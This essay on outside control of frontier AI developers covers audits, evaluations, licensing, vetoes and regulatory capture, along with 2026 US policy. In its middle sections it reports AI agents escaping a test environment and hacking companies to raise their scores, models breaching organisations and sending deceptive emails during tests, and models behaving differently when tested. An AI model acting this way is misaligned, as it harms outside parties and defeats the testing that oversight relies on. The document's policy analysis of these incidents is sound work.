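# Outside control of AI developers in the name of safety, and the risk of capture

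## What outside control and capture mean

Outside control is any power that someone outside a company holds to inspect, condition, delay, stop or direct its work. Auditors and government officials can both hold such power, but in very different forms. An auditor hired by an AI company to check whether it keeps its own safety commitments works under a contract, sees what the contract allows, and writes a report that the company can ignore. A government official with the legal power to order a model withdrawn needs no contract, and a company that ignores the order breaks the law. Six companies accepted outside auditors when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In the same year, the United States government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of them.

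The safety case for such powers is that a company that builds a powerful model knows more about it than anyone else and also earns money from releasing it, so outsiders have reason to want to examine the model themselves. But a power to check or stop a company can also serve other purposes. The company may want to weaken that power or have it used against a rival. An auditor may want to keep a client, and an official may have a quarrel with the company or a trade policy to advance. Economists and political scientists have studied part of this problem, which they call regulatory capture, for more than half a century, mostly in older industries such as railways, airlines, trucking and banking.

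### Who tests, audits and licenses

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. An evaluation is a test of what such a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might have a model attack a set of computer systems and count how many it breaks into. An audit is a check by an independent party that a company meets a stated standard or keeps its own commitments. Because an audit concerns the company's conduct, a developer with a dangerous model can pass one if the standard is lax or the company promised little. Licensing requires a company or model to have official permission before training, release or sale. A licensing rule normally applies only above a threshold, set by test score, computing power or revenue, so that small projects don't need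 approval.

Developers' own staff evaluate models before release, which is not outside control, although outsiders often have little other information to rely on. Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit organisation in California that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, test models with the developers' cooperation.

Governments also employ testers. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three put safety evaluations at the centre of their work and that none had regulatory powers. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Britain and the United States have since renamed their institutes the UK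 AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. A body in that position can report that a model is dangerous but cannot keep it off the market, and it needs the developer's goodwill to test the next one. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both runs evaluations and regulates the AI market across the Union, so it can test a model and enforce the law against its maker.

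### From disclosure to direction

Outside control comes in degrees. From the weakest to the strongest, they are as follows.

- Disclosure obliges a company to tell outsiders something and leaves every decision with the company. A rule that developers must publish the results of their safety tests would be of this kind.
- Inspection lets outsiders look for themselves, as when UK AISI staff run their own tests on a developer's model.
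- Conditions let the company go ahead on stated terms. An official might allow the sale of a model only if it refuses to help with the making of biological weapons.
- Delay makes the company wait while someone reviews its plans. In the American gas industry, reviews by the Federal Power Commission, with the delay they involved, made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent dearer than gas sold within a state, according to a study by Robert Gerwig.
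- A veto stops the company altogether. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, did not let a single new trunk airline start in the three decades after its creation in 1938.
- Direction means that outsiders decide part of what the company does. Regulators who refuse to let a railway close a loss-making line are directing its business.

The order is only rough, because a long delay can have the same effect as a veto if a small firm runs out of money while it waits, or if newer AI models overtake the delayed one within months.

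### What counts as capture

The gas, airline and railway cases come from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the founding text on the subject, by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler proposed that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The common view before him was that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. He reasoned that a government has the power to coerce, which firms lack, and that an industry can try to use this power to get subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Subsidies look the most attractive, but new firms will enter a subsidised industry and take a share. Control over entry keeps the gain with existing firms, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power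 would seek it.

He tested the wider idea on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways but could not yet compete over long distances. If economic interests shaped the limits, states where railways ran mostly short hauls should have had stricter ones, and states with many farm trucks looser ones. Both patterns appeared across the country. States with better highways also allowed heavier trucks, which fits an honest concern for the roads just as well. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was clearer in Texas and Louisiana. There, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one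 could carry 14,000.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though later writers attached it to him. Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the research that followed in *Regulatory Capture*, focusing mostly on utilities. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later article, paraphrases Dal Bó's definition of capture as a process in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Much of the theory he reviewed has three parties: a political authority, an agency that supervises on its behalf, and a firm with information about itself that the other two can't easily observe. The agency may learn some of this information, which gives the firm a reason to reward it for keeping quiet, for example with a bribe. Dal Bó's review also covers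 the "revolving door" between agency and industry jobs, lobbying that works by supplying information, and coercive pressure.

All of this describes how capture could happen. Showing that it did happen is harder, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists have been far too quick to claim it. They define regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation, in law or in application, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply:

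1. an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could defeat;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Suppose a large frontier developer calls for licensing, a legislature adopts it, and the cost of a licence drives out small competitors. This shows that the developer had a motive and benefited, but it does not show capture, because the public may have needed the rule anyway. To show capture, a critic would have to explain what licensing rule the public needed, show that the actual rule differs from it in the developer's favour, and produce evidence that the developer pushed for that difference and got it.

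Showing that a firm benefits from a rule does little to prove capture, because almost any rule helps somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who points out that regulation always redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts an example from Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who built on Stigler's theory. American law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective. This requirement may well be good for health on balance, but its costs weigh more heavily on small innovators than on large, established firms. Neither effect shows whether the large firms arranged the requirement.

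Evidence that someone hoped for capture is also weak evidence that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come round to the railways' view as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the railways to capture the commission, though writers have cited it for generations as proof that they did. The letter does illustrate why a company might prefer a weak regulator to none, and the same would hold for an AI developer that can point worried customers to an undemanding audit.

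Influence alone is not capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues argue in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) that officials need technical knowledge that AI companies have, and that some industry part in making policy is inevitable and desirable. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence the companies had. The sample is small, the interviews are more than two years old, and the rules have changed since, so they are weak evidence about the position today. The experts' fears are more informative. Most worried more about weak rules, or no rules at all, than about the usual concern in popular talk of AI capture, which is that large companies welcome strict rules because the rules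 keep competitors out.

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get a rule or its enforcement weakened below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires. This can happen without any change in the law, as when inspectors stop inspecting, an agency declines to use its powers, or firms move to the most lenient regulator. They mention two American banking agencies that ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. To count as capture, a weakened rule has to meet the same three-part test as a rule that shuts out rivals, because voters may have chosen deregulation and an agency may be short of staff for reasons unrelated to the industry.

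Carpenter and Moss admit that their test's strict demand for proof will miss some real cases, because companies seldom leave a record of their intentions. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are now the more common error. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition that does not make intent a separate requirement. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

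A harder problem is defining the public interest. In the 17 interviews, people named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but innovation, competitiveness and fairness were also named, and a rule that serves one goal may hurt another. Carpenter, writing in the economics publication ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that legislators have passed and courts have upheld. This works tolerably for an old agency with a clear mandate, but badly where a legislature has hardly acted, as with much of AI. It also misses cases where an industry got what it wanted when the statute was written.

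Scholars also disagree about what should follow from a finding of capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are organised and have much at stake, while the public is less organised and less attentive. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm and the law of fraud. Carpenter and Moss would consider that conclusion hasty. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced its benefits but the public still gains on balance. They expect weak capture to be common. If they are right, a licensing scheme that large developers have shaped somewhat in their favour may still be worth having, and the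 sensible response is to repair it.

### Three ways a safety regime can fail

In the classic form of capture, companies shape the rules, and they can do this without paying anyone. Officials who depend on developers for technical knowledge, and who meet few other experts, may come to see the problems as the developers do. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss note that other interests, such as unions or activists, may also value some good, including safety, more than the public does, and may shift a rule toward what they want.

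An auditor who depends on a developer for income or access has a reason to avoid findings that would end the relationship. The auditor may do so without noticing, by settling doubtful points in the developer's favour or by agreeing at the start to a narrow question. Government testers face this risk too. Araujo and colleagues report a worry among analysts that the new institutes' close relationship with the industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. In such cases, the checking can fail even when the rule itself is sound.

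Officials can use a safety power for purposes other than safety. Stigler also recognised that an industry may find itself "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". The crude version is extortion. An economist who worked on an international study of the rules that small firms face described in ProMarket how politicians impose burdens to collect bribes or favours for lifting them. But an honest official may also use a safety power to help domestic firms, win a diplomatic argument or punish a company for its politics, and may believe that the country benefits. The stated safety reason is then a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason for the official's act. Discretion, the room that the law leaves an official to decide either way, makes pretexts hard to catch, but it also lets a conscientious official respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the law was drafted.

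Outsiders sometimes try to detect a pretext by asking whether a measure fits its stated purpose. Stigler applied this test to the American limits on oil imports, which the government defended as a matter of national security. He argued that a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well and sent the profits to the treasury instead of the refiners. Such a mismatch is good reason for suspicion, but it is weak proof of motive, because officials also choose clumsy measures out of haste, compromise or error. Carpenter and Moss find the same weakness in Stigler's method generally.

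## The argument from safety to outside control

The safety case for outside control has five steps.

1. An AI model can harm people who neither built it nor paid for it.
2. The company that built it knows more about it than anyone else.
3. Competition rewards the company that releases early.
4. Courts can make a company pay afterwards, but the largest harms would exceed what it owns.
5. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to act before the harm happens.

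People who accept the first four can still disagree about how much power the fifth calls for.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early, full case for outside control on safety grounds. Some of its 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper named three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone planning or noticing them, and new tools or ways of prompting can add abilities after release. Second, safeguards against misuse can fail, because some users keep looking for ways around them. Third, models spread. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for copies of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms.

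A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, but if the model can have abilities that nobody has noticed, an outside tester may find what the developer missed. Lawsuits are less useful once strangers have downloaded a model, because a court that orders compensation still cannot recall the copies.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They described a series of stronger measures, from safety standards and reporting duties to fines and, finally, requiring a licence to release or even develop a model. They thought only the riskiest activities could justify licensing, and that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

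### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the heads of some frontier developers were themselves arguing for outside control on safety grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety (Amodei 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company during a test. His plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. They would check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, but they could not stop anything it did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian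 states.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and asks that governments be able to block or reverse a release, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. He explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. The power he now proposes would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. One of them would slow the use of AI to build better AI, possibly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

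The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks for less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but it does not ask for a pause. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their reasoning as being that no single company or country can slow down alone. The letter therefore relies mainly on the claim about competition.

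OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents.

Companies that ask for outside control invite suspicion, including the charge that they want rules that hurt their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race between unregulated companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution. The two share most of the premises, but Karpf questions who should hold the power.

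### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million but cause $30 million in expected harm (the possible damage multiplied by its probability). Only $2 million of that harm would fall on the developer, for example through lost business after an accident. The developer expects to come out $8 million ahead, so it releases the model. Society as a whole expects to lose $20 million if the developer's earnings equal the whole benefit, which is a strong assumption. If customers gained more than $20 million beyond what they paid, the release would be worthwhile despite the harm.

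A disclosure rule makes the developer publish the $30 million figure, but the developer still expects to gain $8 million unless someone reacts. Customers might leave, but that would change the decision only if it cost the developer more than $8 million in earnings, and customers who are not in danger have little reason to leave. Disclosure helps more when the people at risk can use the warning, as when a software company repairs a weakness before attackers find it.

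Liability, which makes a developer pay for harm to others, works well against likely, moderate harms but badly against rare, enormous ones. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $10 million but cause an expected $30 million in harm to others. A developer with enough money to pay for all the harm would hold the model back. But if the $30 million represents a 1 per cent chance of a $3 billion disaster, a developer that owns $500 million would release the model. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million. Only a developer with more than $1 billion would hold back. If the $30 million instead represented a 50 per cent chance of $60 million in damage, the developer with $500 million could pay in full, and the threat of lawsuits would stop it.

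This argument is weaker for the richest developers. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. Amodei's example of a catastrophe involves hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company's market value would collapse after such a disaster, so it could not pay out a trillion, but it could pay far more than a start-up. Compensation is a poor remedy for mass deaths in any case. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi. He would make companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful company might owe nothing for an accident.

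A veto-holder who knows the true figures blocks the release and saves society $20 million, but real veto-holders make mistakes. Suppose that 100 models come up for approval, and that five are as dangerous as this one. The other 95 would each bring society a net gain of $8 million. The veto-holder misjudges one in five models in each group. On average, the veto stops four dangerous models, which saves $80 million, and blocks 19 good ones, which costs $152 million, so society would be better off without the veto. If 20 of the 100 models are dangerous, the same veto saves $320 million and costs $128 million. The break-even point is about nine dangerous models in 100, and it falls as the harm grows. If each dangerous model carried an expected harm of $300 million, a single one in 100 would justify the veto, even with the same error rate.

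### What the 2026 incidents show

The incident Amodei cites took place in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to try to score higher. The companies were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

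The attack is direct evidence that outsiders can be harmed, since nobody had asked the agents to attack these companies. It also complicates the claim that the developer knows most. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An outside inspector might have helped OpenAI as well as the public.

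The incident is much weaker evidence that some harms would exceed what a company can pay. Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is well informed but has a stake in the matter, and nobody can confirm his forecast from a small incident.

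The evidence on competition is mixed. OpenAI paused some of its own training afterwards, so a developer can hold back alone, at least for a while. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. One pause after a public embarrassment does not refute this, but it does show that the pressure to carry on has limits.

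Anthropic announced similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Amodei describes the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as less severe than OpenAI's. The public learned of Anthropic's breaches because the company chose to reveal them, months after the first one, which supports the claim that developers know things that outsiders do not. Common Dreams also mentions Meta among the companies whose models broke their developers' safeguards, but only in passing.

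The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches happened during tests, so a law that required permission only for public release would not have prevented them. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, arguing that control over release might not be enough because developers use models internally and thieves can steal them before release. The incidents make a good case for letting outsiders inspect how companies run their tests, but they are much weaker evidence on whether an official should decide which models reach the market.

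### Inspection or a veto

The developer in the example already knows that the expected harm is $30 million, and it releases the model anyway because other people bear most of the harm. Inspection would inform outsiders, but something also has to change the developer's decision. Liability can do this if the developer is able to pay, so the case for a veto also needs the claim that some harms are too large to pay for or impossible to undo.

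A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so an official with the power to order a withdrawal can sometimes wait until after release to decide, though withdrawal comes too late if the harm is quick. If the company instead publishes the model for download, nobody can undo the release, and only a decision beforehand will help. Anderljung and colleagues note that developers have learned a great deal about their models' abilities and weaknesses by releasing them gradually to users. A strict veto before release would give up some of that knowledge, which is another reason to wait where possible.

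To prevent the harm, a veto has to cover every serious competitor, including those abroad. If an official blocks the developer in the example and a rival then releases an equally dangerous model, the harm still happens, and the first developer has lost its earnings without preventing it. This is why both Amodei and the employees want international coordination. Competition is less of a problem for inspection, because a company can usually keep working while it is being inspected.

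The five steps also leave out that a veto holder must be able to tell dangerous models from harmless ones well enough, and must use the veto to block the dangerous ones. Many critics doubt that a veto holder could tell them apart well enough.

One objection is that officials know less than developers. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anderljung and colleagues recommend hiring experts and consulting a wide range of groups so that regulators do not depend on the industry's knowledge. Supporters can also reply that officials need not know as much as developers if developers have to produce the evidence, as drug makers do. This reply works only if officials can recognise bad evidence. The objection is stronger against a veto than against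 inspection, because officials can learn from inspection.

A harder objection is that no test can yet show that a model is safe. Developers cannot test everything a general-purpose model might do, and models sometimes behave differently in tests than in use. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, think regulating models case by case is bound to fail for this reason. They fear companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models before release, but doubts that the results have consequences.

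Tests can still reveal a danger even if they cannot prove that there is none. Suppose that four of 100 models are dangerous, and that tests catch two of them and wrongly flag one safe model. On the figures above, blocking all three saves $40 million and costs $8 million, so the veto is worth having although it misses half of the dangerous models. But if officials or customers treat a pass as proof of safety, they may drop other precautions, and the gain could disappear. An honest regulator would have to explain that a pass means only that the tests found no danger.

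Some critics conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should forbid the most powerful systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. In giving the second reason, he assumes much of what the critics dispute.

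### Models, uses or companies

Other critics accept outside control but think that regulating models is the wrong approach, and many of them want to regulate uses instead. A hospital or a bank would be responsible for what it does with AI, and developers would be free to experiment. This suits harms that depend on context. People can use the same model to write honest advertising or propaganda, and its developer often cannot predict which they will write.

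In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply that some of the most worrying risks arise before anyone uses the model. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users generally cannot detect the deception and may be its victims. Criminals who misuse a model are also unlikely to obey rules about its use. Rules on use are not necessarily lighter, either. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required written risk plans for AI that affects decisions on jobs, loans or insurance. On their reading, a small employer might have needed such a plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

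They are nearly as critical of rules that apply to particular models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough stand-in for danger. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training is also hard to define. A law would have to settle, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

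Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law applying only to models with proven dangerous abilities would reward developers for not testing for them, since a company is unlikely to find a dangerous ability it doesn't test for.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. American law treats many banks and insurers similarly, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a sound product risky. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later. They think AI is closer to banking and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety also depends on how a company monitors its systems, guards its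 secrets and screens its staff.

The 2026 breaches fit this view well. Much of what went wrong was in how companies set up and monitored their tests, which a regulator could examine without deciding when an altered model counts as a new one. But regulating the company does not determine how strong the control should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that company-based rules could range from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants receive, and they take no position on where in that range a law should fall.

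Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be obvious with so few frontier developers. But a threshold would miss a cheap model built by a small firm behind the frontier, even if the model could help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if small firms could build such models, society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit that they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate the models.

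## How audits and evaluations give outsiders power over a developer

For an evaluation to stop a model, someone has to get access to the model, choose a test, decide which score counts as dangerous, interpret the result and act on it. Different people may make each of these decisions. Even a very demanding test takes no control away from a company if nobody outside it can act on the result, but an easy test does if the result lets an official decide when the company can release the model.

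### From access to consequence

Unless a law or contract requires access, the developer decides who sees the model, in which version and for how long. A tester who can only send the model questions learns how it answers customers, but must also be able to switch off its safeguards to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. In August 2026 American officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A late version closely resembles the product, but the company's staff may already have used it internally for months, and testers find any serious problem just before the launch.

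Whoever chooses a test can strongly influence its result. In July 2026 UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, deliberately giving the models internet access and turning off important safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. They might have taken fewer such actions with the safeguards on. Both tests would be legitimate, since one examines the model and the other examines the product, but a regulator who saw only the first could form a very different impression from one who saw only the second.

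A threshold turns a score into a legal or practical category. If a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, it faces review under a threshold of 50 but not under one of 70. Danger rarely begins at an exact score, so setting the threshold involves judgement. Publishing the threshold before any testing removes most of an official's discretion, whereas an official who keeps it secret, or can change it after seeing the scores, retains that discretion and may know which company each choice will affect.

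Findings also need interpretation. UK AISI explained that the 19 actions it reported came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. A hostile reader could still report 19 attacks, and a friendly one a handful of lapses. Who receives the findings also matters. A report to a government or the public gives outsiders a reason to act, while a report only to the developer informs the people who already control the model.

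The consequence of a test result may follow automatically or depend on someone's decision. Under an automatic rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above a threshold, officials cannot do favours for developers, but errors in the test carry through to the outcome. A discretionary rule lets officials correct false alarms, but also lets them ignore valid warnings.

### Who decides about flagged models

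Suppose developers finish 20 models a year and two of them are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 3.6 harmless ones. The test classifies most models correctly, but two thirds of the models it flags are harmless because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one.

A flag alone therefore cannot determine whether a model should be released. Blocking every flagged model would keep 3.6 harmless ones from the public each year, while clearing them all would make the test useless as protection. Somebody has to review each flagged model, and that person has the power to block more than a quarter of the industry's models. Outsiders will find these decisions hard to check, because an official can defend clearing an ally's model by truthfully saying that most flagged models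 are harmless, and can defend blocking a critic's model by pointing to the flag.

Whoever sets the threshold determines how often this happens. With a higher threshold, the test might catch only half of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would then flag 1.9 models a year, one dangerous and 0.9 harmless. The official would have far fewer decisions to make, but the test would miss one dangerous model a year instead of one every five years.

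A second test can reduce the discretion with less of a downside. If the 5.4 flagged models take another test with the original error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 1.6 dangerous and 0.7 harmless models remain flagged. Less than a third of the flagged models are then harmless, and the two tests together miss about two dangerous models every five years. In practice, similar tests often make similar mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The error rates are invented, but the difficulty arises whenever dangerous models are rare and false alarms are fairly common.

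### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could have their models tested.

If a developer consents, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get it early. The public release may come well after that. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq describes the change as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation. In the example above, the 3.6 harmless models would together wait up to 108 days a year under the 30-day limit and up to 324 days under the 90-day limit.

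The test is a classified benchmark that measures hacking and other cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition of a "covered frontier model". The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director, but they cannot outvote the NSA.

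The threshold is classified too, and developers and researchers will learn it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy has a legitimate purpose here, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But a company that cannot see the test or the threshold cannot tell whether the NSA applied them correctly or treated a competitor the same way.

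The order sets no formal penalty for designation. It expressly bars officials from using its section on testing to require a licence or permit for developing or releasing models. But departments keep the powers they hold under other laws, and a president can replace the order with another. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who disputed a designation would have to base its claim on some other law.

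### Who chooses the trusted partners

A company in the framework can "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select the trusted partners. The order's stated aims for early access are secure innovation and stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure. Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing among applicants.

Early access is valuable because a model that is very good at finding software weaknesses lets a bank or a power company repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 to roughly 50 organisations and announced an expansion to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Until then a developer could decide alone who got early access, but under the framework officials have a say. Mondaq advises critical infrastructure operators to approach the agencies early if they want access.

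Government involvement has advantages, since a developer might favour its largest customers, while the government may know that a small water company badly needs protection. But the word "collaborate" does not specify who decides when the two disagree. Outsiders also could not see the results in August, when Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear who the partners would be and whether foreign governments could qualify.

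### What the framework became

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and presented it at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

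Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to their accounts in Axios, a covered model is closed (its developer does not publish it for download), has state-of-the-art abilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the accounts are right, officials have more discretion than the order suggests, since the order refers to a threshold on a cyber benchmark. Various officials, rather than a single agency, take part in the review, which may bring in more expertise but makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a decision.

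The review also affects work inside the company. During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed records of who uses it. Nolan points out that earlier proposals often neglected companies' internal use of unreleased models. These limits could fill that gap, and the July incidents at OpenAI make it look serious. They could also slow down a developer that uses its newest model to write software, because it would lose some of that help for up to a month.

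The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is harder to assess. The framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers of open models have little reason to care about that. American developers of open models escape the review, which could help them catch up, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan reports both views, but neither side has yet produced evidence such as sales figures.

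Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The case for hiding the benchmark does not extend easily to the whole framework. The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, and rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners would hardly help an attacker.

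Thierer's charge goes further than the evidence. The framework is voluntary, and nobody has shown that officials stopped a company from releasing a model because it refused a review. But a small developer that did not attend the meeting cannot easily find out whether the framework covers its next model, and this uncertainty may influence its plans.

### The Accord and its deadlines

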